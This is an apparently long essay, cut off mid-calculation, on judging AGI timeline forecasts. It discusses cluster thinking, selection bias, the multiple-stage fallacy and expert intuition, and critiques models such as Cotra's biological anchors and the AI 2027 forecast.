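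In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky draws a distinction, related to Sinick's, between *sequence thinking* and *cluster thinking*. Sequence thinking means putting all of one's best guesses into a single model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means considering a question from several perspectives and weighing the answers, while limiting the influence of any very uncertain perspective.

He compares two imaginary charities, one that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research that might help people colonise space. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each. They halve the vaccine charity's estimate twice, to allow for optimism and organisational problems. They cut the space charity's estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The space charity can still come out ahead, because the first estimate can be arbitrarily large.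 The cluster thinker uses the same information but treats the space calculation as one uncertain point in that charity's favour, and judges that the vaccine charity's better organisation, expert support and track record outweigh it.

By this definition, Elena's sum isn't cluster thinking, because she combined her many small inputs in one formula and accepted the result. A cluster thinker would treat her 60% as the output of one fairly uncertain model and weigh it against other evidence, such as surveys of AI researchers and the record of past predictions about dramatic new technologies. Karnofsky also thinks that unusual conclusions need firmer support, so his method would probably put her estimate below 60%.

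Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for making better decisions, and says that people often use it to reach a decision without settling what they believe. In his example, the cluster thinker picks the vaccine charity without estimating how likely space colonisation is. So his essay helps explain why someone can sensibly prepare for AGI in 2030 without a short argument, but it gives less support to the claim that their credence should be 60%.

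He doesn't want people to give up explicit models either. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions, produces original ideas and can lead to a deeper understanding of a subject.

### Sempere's objections

The forecaster Nuño Sempere is sceptical of many arguments for existential risk from AI, and two of his objections apply just as well to short timelines. He distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts, and he thinks people have put more effort into finding arguments on one side than on the other.

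A long argument can be unlikely to hold even if each step is likely. Ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, are only about 35% likely to all be true. Imprecise concepts make this worse because a word can change its meaning between steps. Someone might argue that AI can now do software engineering, that software engineering is most of AI research, and that automating AI research leads quickly to AGI. "Software engineering" might mean well-specified tasks with automatic tests in the first step, and everything that engineers at an AI company do in the second. Each step could be true under some meaning of the term, even if no single meaning makes them all true. It is hard to adjust the probability for this because the person making the argument usually doesn't notice the change.

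This is less of a problem for Elena than for someone relying on a single chain of reasoning, because her considerations support the conclusion separately. But some of the ten may themselves be chains. If several of them use "AI research" in the same loose way, they can all be wrong for the same reason.

Karnofsky's experience is a partial reply. He too is wary of long chains of reasoning, but he writes that he often underestimated them because he didn't know how much work had gone into the details. For example, he at first thought that people concerned with the long-term future were using naive logic to decide which global catastrophes to worry about most. He later came to see their views as extremely important and better researched than he had thought. He suggests asking how much someone has investigated and tested the steps, as well as how many there are. This won't help much when the forecaster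 hasn't written the steps down.

The objection about selection applies directly to Elena's sum. Suppose ten facts favour AGI by 2030 and ten equally strong facts count against it, so that a person who knew all twenty would stay at 10%. If her community has found nine of the facts in favour and only three of those against, she ends up at about 35%. Her list is misleading even if every item on it is true and independent and her arithmetic is correct. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend years on the question than people who expect it in 2080, so a lopsided search is quite likely.

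To apply Bayes' rule, Elena should ask how likely her community would have been to find nine such arguments if AGI were *not* coming by 2030. If it would have found about nine anyway, the number is very weak evidence for AGI by 2030, which is a reason to move back towards her starting probability. This doesn't show that any of the nine is wrong, or that AGI is far away.

Critics raised the same worry about Sinick's method. One argued that whether people come up with a weak argument depends more on what they already believe than on what is true. Another suggested that someone surrounded by people on one side should ignore the number of arguments and compare the best one from each side. Sinick accepted that selection and overlap were serious weaknesses, and said it was better to use both methods together than to rely only on many weak arguments. He also thought that a true claim tends to have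 more and better arguments for it than a false one. On important questions, he recommended asking opponents for their arguments and comparing the two lists.

As another precaution, he suggested asking what the world would look like if the claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and then checking them. This reduces selection bias because failed predictions count too. It is harder to do honestly with AGI because most people who care about the question have already seen the main evidence. Elena would have to predict things she doesn't know yet, such as how AI will perform on a type of work nobody has tested.

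### Splitting a forecast into steps

Sceptics about AGI can also mislead themselves by listing the things that have to happen first, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how this went wrong for the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

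Part of the problem is that each probability has to assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. Trump was a much stronger candidate after winning the early contests than he had seemed to Silver in August, and it is hard to imagine such a surprise vividly enough to adjust by the right amount. Some stages may also be unnecessary because there are other routes to the outcome. People also tend to avoid very high probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can push almost any total towards zero by continuing to add stages.

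The same thing can happen with a timeline. Suppose Gita thinks AGI by 2030 requires five things: investment keeps growing, AI learns to complete month-long software projects, this greatly speeds up AI research, the gains spread to other intellectual work, and no government stops the process. If she gives each of them 60%, she gets about 8%. Then she estimates each one again, assuming the earlier ones have happened. She keeps 60% for investment, but raises the next three to 75%, 80% and 85%. She leaves the last at 60%, because governments may be more willing to step in once AI is that capable. Now she gets about 18%, and she still hasn't allowed for any other route to AGI.

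The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method altogether, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". His other example of the fallacy was a blog post by jefftk that estimated the chance of cryonics working, which means preserving people at death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) replied that he had used conditional probabilities and saw no serious alternative route to revival. He had wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had come out above a threshold he set in advance. He conceded that an earlier version had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

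jefftk also pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples, and that businesses use this method all the time. They estimate what share of visitors to a website will go on to each step towards a purchase, and the result is usually much better than a single overall guess. That is good evidence that there is nothing wrong with the multiplication itself. But a company can measure each step on thousands of visitors, whereas nobody can measure how often faster AI research leads to AGI. Silver's case doesn't settle much either, since Arbital accepts that a low initial probability for Trump may have been reasonable.

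Multiplying the probabilities of the steps seems most useful for showing Gita which step she doubts most and whether her overall credence fits her other beliefs. If she thought AGI by 2030 was 40% likely before she started, she shouldn't automatically replace that with the 18% she got by multiplying. She should look for a route she missed or a step she rated too low, and if she finds neither, she should probably lower the 40%.

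People with short timelines can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a person who lists many possible routes to an event, gives each a moderate probability, and adds them up. Suppose someone sees five routes to AGI by 2030 and gives each a 20% chance. Adding them gives 100%, which would be correct only if no two routes could both succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 67%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as continued growth in computing power, it could be as low as 20%. People rarely do the addition and just say there are many ways to get to AGI, so a listener can't tell which figure they have in mind.

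## When an expert's intuition counts as evidence

Elena could at least list her ten considerations. Other forecasters have only a strong sense, from years of watching the field, that AGI is close. Chess masters and experienced nurses make very good judgments based on this kind of feeling, so a listener shouldn't dismiss it automatically. But stock traders' strong feelings deserve much less trust.

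### Kulveit's comparison with AlphaGo

Jan Kulveit, the researcher who worries about demands for legibility, explains the problem using AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. He divides it into two parts. One searches through possible continuations of the game, and a Go player can follow the results because they are sequences of positions. The other is a neural network that rates how promising a position is. Its ratings depend on a huge number of earlier games, and nobody can easily trace them to particular ones. A full printout of the search would therefore leave out the most important part of how AlphaGo picks its moves.

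Kulveit thinks human reasoning has the same two parts. People can write down some of their steps, but those steps rely on judgements they can't break down further, which they call intuition or taste. He says mastery of a field often consists of having good judgement of this kind.

He also thinks that one mental process reaches conclusions and another produces justifications for them. Suppose a forecaster feels that AGI is close and only afterwards thinks of an argument, such as a trend in benchmark scores. The forecaster may sincerely offer this argument as the reason, but if a critic refutes it, their credence hardly changes, because it never depended on the argument. This looks like stubbornness to the critic, and it may be, but it may also be a sensible response if the critic hasn't addressed the forecaster's real evidence.

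Insisting on explicit reasons can therefore backfire. It encourages people to defend an intuition with arguments they don't rely on. It can also make them worse at the task. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would be a much weaker player. And some people will give up a good judgement when someone refutes the poor argument they gave for it.

Kulveit illustrates this with a conversation about whether to get someone to adopt Getting Things Done, a system for organising one's work. One speaker feels it won't help. When the other asks why, the doubter cites research from two Twitter threads, hears that the studies are weak, and gives in. In Kulveit's improved version, the doubter admits having no transparent explanation, but says the feeling probably comes from meeting about a hundred people on various courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than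 half the time.

His remedy is to say what experience trained the intuition and how often it has been right. This is a big improvement, but the other speaker still can't tell from "more than half" how much to change their estimate. Suppose the feeling is right 60% of the time. If such systems fail for 60% of people anyway, the feeling adds nothing. If they fail for only 30%, it raises the odds of failure from 3:7 to 6:4, a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which is far stronger than any of Elena's considerations. So people who report an intuition's record should also say how common the event is overall.

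Kulveit thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and he wants some people to specialise in it. But he believes some of the main disagreements about AI alignment currently come down to taste. The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have each thought about AI safety for more than a decade. Kulveit compares a newcomer reading them to a Go novice who watches two grandmasters disagree about a position and can't have them play it out.

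That last difference matters a lot for timelines. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so both AlphaGo and a grandmaster have had their intuitions corrected many times. Nobody has been able to test their intuitions about when AGI will arrive against a long series of past cases. And when people with similar experience have opposite intuitions, that experience evidently doesn't lead reliably to the right answer.

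### Do people invent their reasons?

Kulveit bases his account of invented arguments mostly on experience, but psychologists have also studied how people explain their own responses. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that people explain a response by relying on theories about what would plausibly cause it. A forecaster who cites a benchmark trend may likewise be citing something that would persuade a reasonable person, whether or not it persuaded the forecaster.

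In one study, people chose between pairs of stockings. The position of a pair affected their choice, but they explained it by qualities such as brightness. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of such explanations, describes more charitable readings of their answers. The position may have made a pair look brighter, so that the person gave a real reason based on a false impression. Or the person may have taken "why?" as a request to justify the choice rather than to say what caused it. A forecaster who is asked why AGI is close could easily take the question the same way.

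There is also evidence that people know something about how they decide. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports experiments in which people choosing things like homes and films described their own decision process more accurately than observers did, although the observers also did fairly well. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book in which Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious judgement fails to replicate. Kulveit is probably right that forecasters sometimes invent their reasons, but that doesn't justify assuming that any particular forecaster has done so.

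*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning* asked people to rate the reasoning of imaginary characters. People preferred characters who thought carefully to those who answered quickly by intuition, even when both had the same test score. A forecaster with a good intuitive record therefore has an incentive to make up an analysis, because it might win more trust than admitting that the forecast was intuitive.

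### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying how well experts such as fire commanders judge by intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his on showing how intuition goes wrong. They set out to compare their views, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they adopt the view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of patterns stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only under two conditions:

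- **A regular environment.** There must be stable relationships between cues that a person could notice and what happens next, even if the person can't name the cues.
- **A chance to learn it.** The person needs prolonged practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires, so the commander's sense of danger deserves trust. Intuition can deserve trust even when outcomes involve a lot of chance. Poker players often lose hands they played well, but the better bets pay off over time, and players can learn to spot them.

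Kahneman and Klein describe individual stock prices and long-term political events as effectively unpredictable, and call such environments "zero-validity". For politics, they cite a study by Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated and experienced experts made no better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. AI forecasters don't cause AGI by predicting it, but they can have a milder version of his problem if the main feedback on their timelines is whether their friends agree.

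An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and strongly felt that he knew how each one would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how well the information fits together, whatever its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence tends to make people overconfident. Elena's double-counted evidence could easily make her overconfident in this way.

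### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Intuitions about the date of AGI fail the second condition because nobody has had any practice at getting the answer right. No forecast of AGI has come true, and the only feedback so far has been that the earliest predicted dates passed without it.

It is harder to say whether they fail the first condition. AGI depends partly on things that have changed fairly steadily, such as computing power, and in that respect it may be more predictable than politics. But it also depends on wars, regulation and decisions by a few companies, which are the sort of thing Tetlock's experts couldn't foresee. Even if AGI has reliable early signs, nobody has yet seen which signs come before it.

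None of this shows that AGI is far away. A researcher who "just can't see it happening" before 2050 has had no more practice at predicting AGI than one who feels it coming in 2028. If neither can offer more than a feeling, a listener should give both feelings little weight and rely on other evidence.

Forecasts of next year's benchmark results are much more promising because they resolve within a year. Suppose Hana has predicted the best score on twelve AI benchmarks every year for five years. She has sixty results to learn from, and other people can score her predictions. She still gets much less practice than a football forecaster, who sees new results every week. Montgomery and Lee (2021), in *Expert and novice sensitivity to environmental regularities in predicting NFL games*, found that experts' predictions for the 2017 American football season made nearly optimal use of regularities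 such as home advantage. Hana waits a year for each set of results, and one surprisingly good model can raise all twelve scores at once, so she may learn only a handful of separate lessons from her sixty results.

Suppose her record is excellent and she says that AGI by 2030 feels 70% likely. Kahneman and Klein would be wary, because professionals can be skilled at some tasks but not at others that look closely related, which they call "fractionated expertise". A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman thinks this helps explain overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements and very little on their long-term ones, and success with short-term judgements makes them feel sure of their long-term ones.

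Skill at one task can fail to carry over to another with the same logical structure. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (2016) asked basketball writers, analysts, commentators and executives at the sports network ESPN to give probabilities for each game in a playoff series and for the result of the whole series. The game probabilities imply a probability for the series, and the experts' series forecasts missed it by 6.7 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for readers. The experts' rules of thumb worked less well on an equivalent problem about jars of coloured marbles. The study tested consistency rather than accuracy, but it suggests that part of the experts' skill was tied to basketball.

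Hana's two tasks also differ in structure. Her estimate for 2030 requires her to predict benchmark scores several years ahead, judge what scores would amount to AGI, and allow for the chance that someone stops the process. Her record is evidence that she can predict scores for the early part of that period. It is almost no evidence that she can judge what scores would amount to AGI, and many of the people who disagree with her would object to that judgment.

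Some of her skill should still carry over. Tom Adams, who writes about predicting college basketball, argues that forecasting is partly a skill separate from knowledge of the subject, and that good forecasters rely heavily on how often similar things have happened before. Hana probably has good habits, such as noticing when she is too sure. A listener should give her 70% estimate more weight than the same estimate from someone with no record, but much less weight than her forecast for next year's scores. She could make that estimate more credible by building a record on questions closer to AGI, such as by predicting three years ahead when AI will first complete some kind of work that it can't yet do at all.

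### Does giving reasons spoil the judgement?

If Hana's feeling does contain real skill, asking her to explain it might damage it, as Kulveit fears. The best-known experiments on this are in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In the first, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam, and some of them analysed why they felt as they did. The preferences of those who did this agreed less with experts' ratings than the other students' did.

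In the second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some thought about their reasons for liking or disliking each course, while others rated how much each piece of information affected them. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws attention to features that are easy to mention but unimportant, and that rating every feature makes the options seem more alike.

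In the version of the jam study that Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel demonstrate for students, the experimenter throws the written reasons away, and a second experimenter doesn't know which participants wrote any. This makes it harder to explain the result by saying that participants felt obliged to give ratings that matched their reasons.

Another problem is that a student who disagrees with experts about jam hasn't clearly made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this in a later study by having people choose a poster to take home and judge it for themselves. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* recounts that those who had deliberated were less satisfied a few weeks later. But the only purpose of a poster is to please its owner, so an immediate reaction is an unusually good guide to which one to pick, and nobody has shown that it is a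 good guide to when AGI will arrive.

Basketball forecasts are a closer comparison, because they turn out right or wrong. In *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, Adams describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which self-described basketball experts predicted eight games in each of two college tournaments. One group had to analyse each game and list three reasons for its prediction, while the other had to go with its gut feeling. The group that gave reasons got 65.2% right and the other got 70.4%, so giving reasons made predictions somewhat worse. But picking the betting market's favourites would have got 78.1% right, so the odds were a better guide than either group.

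Adams also describes research in which Tina Kiesler and colleagues gave people a 25-question basketball test and asked them to predict tournament games. Up to a point, people who knew more predicted better, but the most knowledgeable did worst of all. Their stated reasons showed that this was because they relied on particular facts about the teams and gave too little weight to how the teams had generally done. A reader could look for the same fault in an AGI forecast, where an author may describe the newest models in detail but never mention how long earlier technologies took to go from impressive demonstrations to wide use.

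Other results are less worrying for people who ask for reasons. In one set of experiments, participants who had to justify how they made their judgements were about as accurate as those who didn't, and were less confident only on the questions where they gave a justification. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) adds that giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings as it does novices'. Halberstadt and Levine's result seems to count against this, unless their participants overestimated their knowledge of basketball.

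Giving reasons probably does some harm when a person has a good intuition and the important cues are hard to put into words, but little when the person has no skill. Forecasters don't know which of these describes them, but they can avoid most of the danger by writing down a number before looking for reasons. If the reasons change their mind, they can record the second number as well. On questions that resolve, they will eventually learn which number tends to be better.

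### Inspecting an intuition

Asking experts about particular cases can reveal more about an intuition than asking them "why?" Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't at first say how. Researchers then asked them about particular cases they remembered and identified a range of cues, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Follow-up work confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses.

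An interviewer could try this with a forecaster by asking what they saw on the days their timeline changed and what they had expected to see instead. This would probably produce a more useful list than asking for their best arguments. But the researchers were able to compare the nurses' cues with what happened to the babies, and nobody can yet do the same for AGI.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to examine one of his own intuitions. He had become increasingly convinced that AI was dangerous, but still hesitated to accept that it was both fairly near and very risky. He listed what seemed to be causing the hesitation and sorted the items by whether they should affect his credence.

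Several items clearly shouldn't count as evidence. He enjoyed disagreeing with the people around him. He wanted children, and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for them to die young. He also disliked that he would be embarrassed if the danger never came, but would get no credit if it did because nobody would be left to give it. He would have felt all of this whether or not AI was dangerous, so these feelings have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

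The exercise also exposed an inconsistency. He suspected AI experts who worried about AI of finding their own subject conveniently important, but he thought other people who worried didn't know enough. He would have found a reason to discount the worry whoever expressed it, so his suspicion was weak evidence that the worry was wrong. He later added that both groups might be biased because AI is exciting, which is a fair point and justifies some of the suspicion.

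He thought other hesitations might be justified: predicting technology is very hard, many intelligent people disagree about the risk, and the story of imminent utopia or doom resembles those some religions tell. He treated these mostly as subjects for more research, and noted that because prediction is hard, it is hard to rule out short timelines as well as long ones.

This is unusually honest self-examination, and readers can check how he sorted his reasons, though not the feelings behind them. But he didn't say how much any item affected his credence, and Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests he may have missed some of the real influences. He also sorted only his reasons for doubt. Anyone who removes the bad reasons from only one side will tend to move towards the other, however good or bad the reasons there are.

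A forecaster with a short timeline should therefore start with whatever makes AGI feel close, including the excitement of living at an important moment and the opinions of friends. Kahneman and Klein recommend a technique of Klein's called a premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 an 80% chance could imagine that it is 2035 and AGI still hasn't arrived. If several of their explanations seem quite likely and they hadn't allowed for them, 80% is probably too high.

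## What forecasting models explain and what they leave to judgement

A forecaster who wants to offer more than intuition can build a model, a set of formulas that turns assumptions about AI progress into a date. Readers can then change an assumption and see how far the date moves. But a forecaster could also start with a date, choose assumptions that lead to it, and present the model as the reason, and readers couldn't tell from the formulas that this had happened.

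Ajeya Cotra published a model in 2020, and people can now see which of its inputs were wrong. Eli Lifland and his colleagues have published several since then and explained most of their changes, including some that critics prompted.

### Biological anchors

Cotra wrote her "biological anchors" report at Open Philanthropy, before she moved to METR. She asked how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and when developers would have that much. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

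1. Guess how much computation the training needs by comparing it with something in biology. One of these *anchors* used the computing power of a human brain, and another used all the brains in the history of animal evolution.
2. Give each anchor a weight and average them.
3. Estimate how fast developers' computing power will grow, from their spending and the falling price of chips.
4. Add *algorithmic progress*, which means better methods that let developers train an equally good AI with less computation. *Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for these methods.
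5. Find the year when effective compute reaches the amount from step 2.

This gave her a central estimate of about 2050. In early 2026, Scott Alexander looked back at the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and thought she had got most of the steps roughly right. Her forecast of the huge growth in data centre spending was close. But she assumed that algorithmic progress would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and according to the research group Epoch, the real figure was about 200%.

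A simplified version shows how much that matters. Alexander puts the distance Cotra's model had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, then:

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(g)

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's assumption) | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
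| 1.7× (the study she mainly relied on) | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.0× (Epoch), other inputs unchanged | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| 3.0×, other inputs also corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's real calculation was more complicated and gave a later date, but correcting this one input would have moved it a long way too.

The study Cotra relied on covered six image-recognition models. It found that the computation needed to match a result from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Later research found that the apparent rate differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and the task in the study she used was easy.

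She had warned readers that she had done very little research on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other main input. The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic of the report, praised her for admitting this but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Because she had set out her inputs so clearly, John Crox could later compare them with real data one at a time. He did this for Tom Davidson's extended version, which added the effect of AI on AI research and gave a median of 2043. With Epoch's numbers, it gives 2030.

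Critics had attacked the anchors, some of which were very strange, but Alexander found that the strange ones hardly mattered. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast date.

Readers who relied on the model's range of dates would still have been badly misled, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for some of the most important inputs.

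A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less charitable explanation: social pressure had largely fixed the conclusion in advance. The commenter thought that if Cotra had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. As evidence, the commenter cited her 2022 revision, which moved her median to about 2040 and which she attributed mainly to "thinking about things more" and talking to people, not to events in the world. By the commenter's account, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

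Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom over the algorithmic progress input, because there was really only one study to use, and that checking the details had made him less suspicious. That is a good answer about algorithmic progress, but it doesn't address Cotra's later revision, which moved the date ten years earlier with little new evidence. Her judgement could therefore have moved the first version's date by close to ten years. Readers could see why her inputs led to 2050, but other inputs that she later found reasonable led to 2040.

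### Benchmarks and gaps

By late 2024, forecasters could test AI on parts of the work they expected it to automate, so they no longer had to compare it with the brain. Lifland's reply to Sotala that December used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. His "benchmarks and gaps" argument has five steps:

1. Choose a target. Lifland's was AI that speeds up algorithmic progress about fivefold, mostly by automating research engineering.
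2. Choose the most relevant benchmark, which he thought was RE-Bench.
3. Extrapolate the scores to see when AI will *saturate* it, meaning that it does about as well as the test can measure. He gave this a chance of roughly 50% by the end of 2025.
4. List the gaps between the benchmark and the target. Real projects take longer, involve more code and give poorer feedback, and the AI also has to be cheap and fast.
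5. Estimate how long AI will take to cross the gaps. Lifland thought a few years was quite plausible, which would put the target within reach by the end of 2028.

He called the last step the most important. He said it required many judgement calls because there was little data on how fast AI crosses such gaps, and he expected people with strong intuitions about long timelines to disagree with him about it.

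In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked out the argument in much more detail the following April. They counted RE-Bench as saturated at an average score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. The curve they fitted to past scores reached 1.5 during 2026, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Saturation by the end of 2025 had been an even bet four months earlier, but by this definition it was now an optimistic forecast.

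It is unclear whether any AI met that standard before 2026. METR reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, and the standard also required the AI to cost no more than a human doing the same work. The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts rely on other measures. Step 3 was meant to be the step anyone could check, but they can only check it if somebody keeps running the test and publishing the results.

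For the gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate they would take to cross, and so did two professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch. These are their median estimates:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
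| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland and Jurkovic had much better data for the first two rows than for the other five. The medians in the first two rows add up to about 25, 22 and 26 months, and those in the other five to about 18, 11 and 48 months, though adding medians is only approximate. Nearly all the disagreement about the total therefore comes from the rows with weaker data. The agreement on the first two rows is partly luck, since FutureSearch expected a smaller gap in task length and a larger one in cost and speed.

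Lifland explained how he got six months for feedback. He guessed that AI would lose 1–18 months of progress if it couldn't make many scored attempts at each task. He thought this was 5–50% of the distance between RE-Bench and really vague tasks, and that AI would already have covered 50–90% of that distance by then. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine these ranges, and it gave 0.8–45 months, which seemed roughly right to him. Six is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Anyone can follow and dispute these steps, but someone else could just as easily have chosen ranges that gave two months or twenty.

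There may also be gaps that nobody has listed. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI, but agreed that people had once made this mistake about chess. The last row of the table is meant to cover such surprises, and FutureSearch allowed almost three times as long for them as Lifland did.

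### The AI 2027 model and its critic

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote their forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about companies automating AI research. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. The forecast is for a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The AI also has to be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers.

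One of the two methods was benchmarks and gaps, and the other extrapolated METR's time horizons. A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In early 2025 the best AI had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this was doubling every 4.5 months. They then had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones.

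They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, and another 45% to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that trend, n doublings take:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n gets, the answer stays below 45. Starting from March 2025, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028.

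titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, pointed out how strange this is. Getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten work-years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 *nanoseconds*, it would need about 52 doublings, but they would take only 45 months. So starting with a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the result by just eight months. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years. A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full model, and the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

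Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the case for faster doublings is much stronger for long tasks. An AI that can do a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, but going from one day to ten might take many. So they wouldn't apply this curve to an AI that started with nanosecond-long tasks. This reasonably defends expecting some speed-up, but not a figure of exactly 10%, and they agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They also withdrew one of their arguments for the speed-up and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

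Lifland had already changed some of this in a May 2025 update, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. He made the speed-up more likely at longer horizons and let its size vary. The biggest change was to account better for diminishing returns to research. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the benchmarks-and-gaps method. AI hadn't changed much in those few weeks, so nearly all of the 15–18 month shift came from his changes to the model.

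The code also contained a bug, which the forecasters disclosed in December 2025, that overstated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the code gave a speed-up of about 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9. The bug made Lifland's median about nine months too early.

titotal's more basic objection was that the authors had modelled things for which they had almost no data. Lifland thought they had to, because the alternative was to leave out factors that clearly matter. He seems right about that, since ignoring a possible speed-up amounts to assuming there won't be one. But readers also need to know which parts are guesses. In the exchange with titotal, Lifland accepted that the forecast didn't say so prominently. He was reluctant to add a warning because people outside his community might conclude that the model was useless, though he admitted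 that this could be motivated reasoning.

He and his co-authors did add one in December 2025. They wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and that this was necessary because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. By then the story and its graphs had been circulating for eight months. Readers who had mistaken the forecast for a simple extrapolation of data had some reason to feel misled, even though the tables of guesses had been there from the start.

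### From 16 hours to a work-year

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a single model. Its first major milestone is the automated coder, and it still depended on a guess about how long a time horizon an AI would need to reach that milestone. About three months later Kokotajlo cut his median guess for that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, the AI Futures Project reported.

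It is possible to work out roughly what that cut does. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The forecasters count only working time, so a work-year is 2,000 hours. The number of doublings from 16 hours to one work-year is:

log₂(2,000 / 16) = log₂(125) ≈ 7

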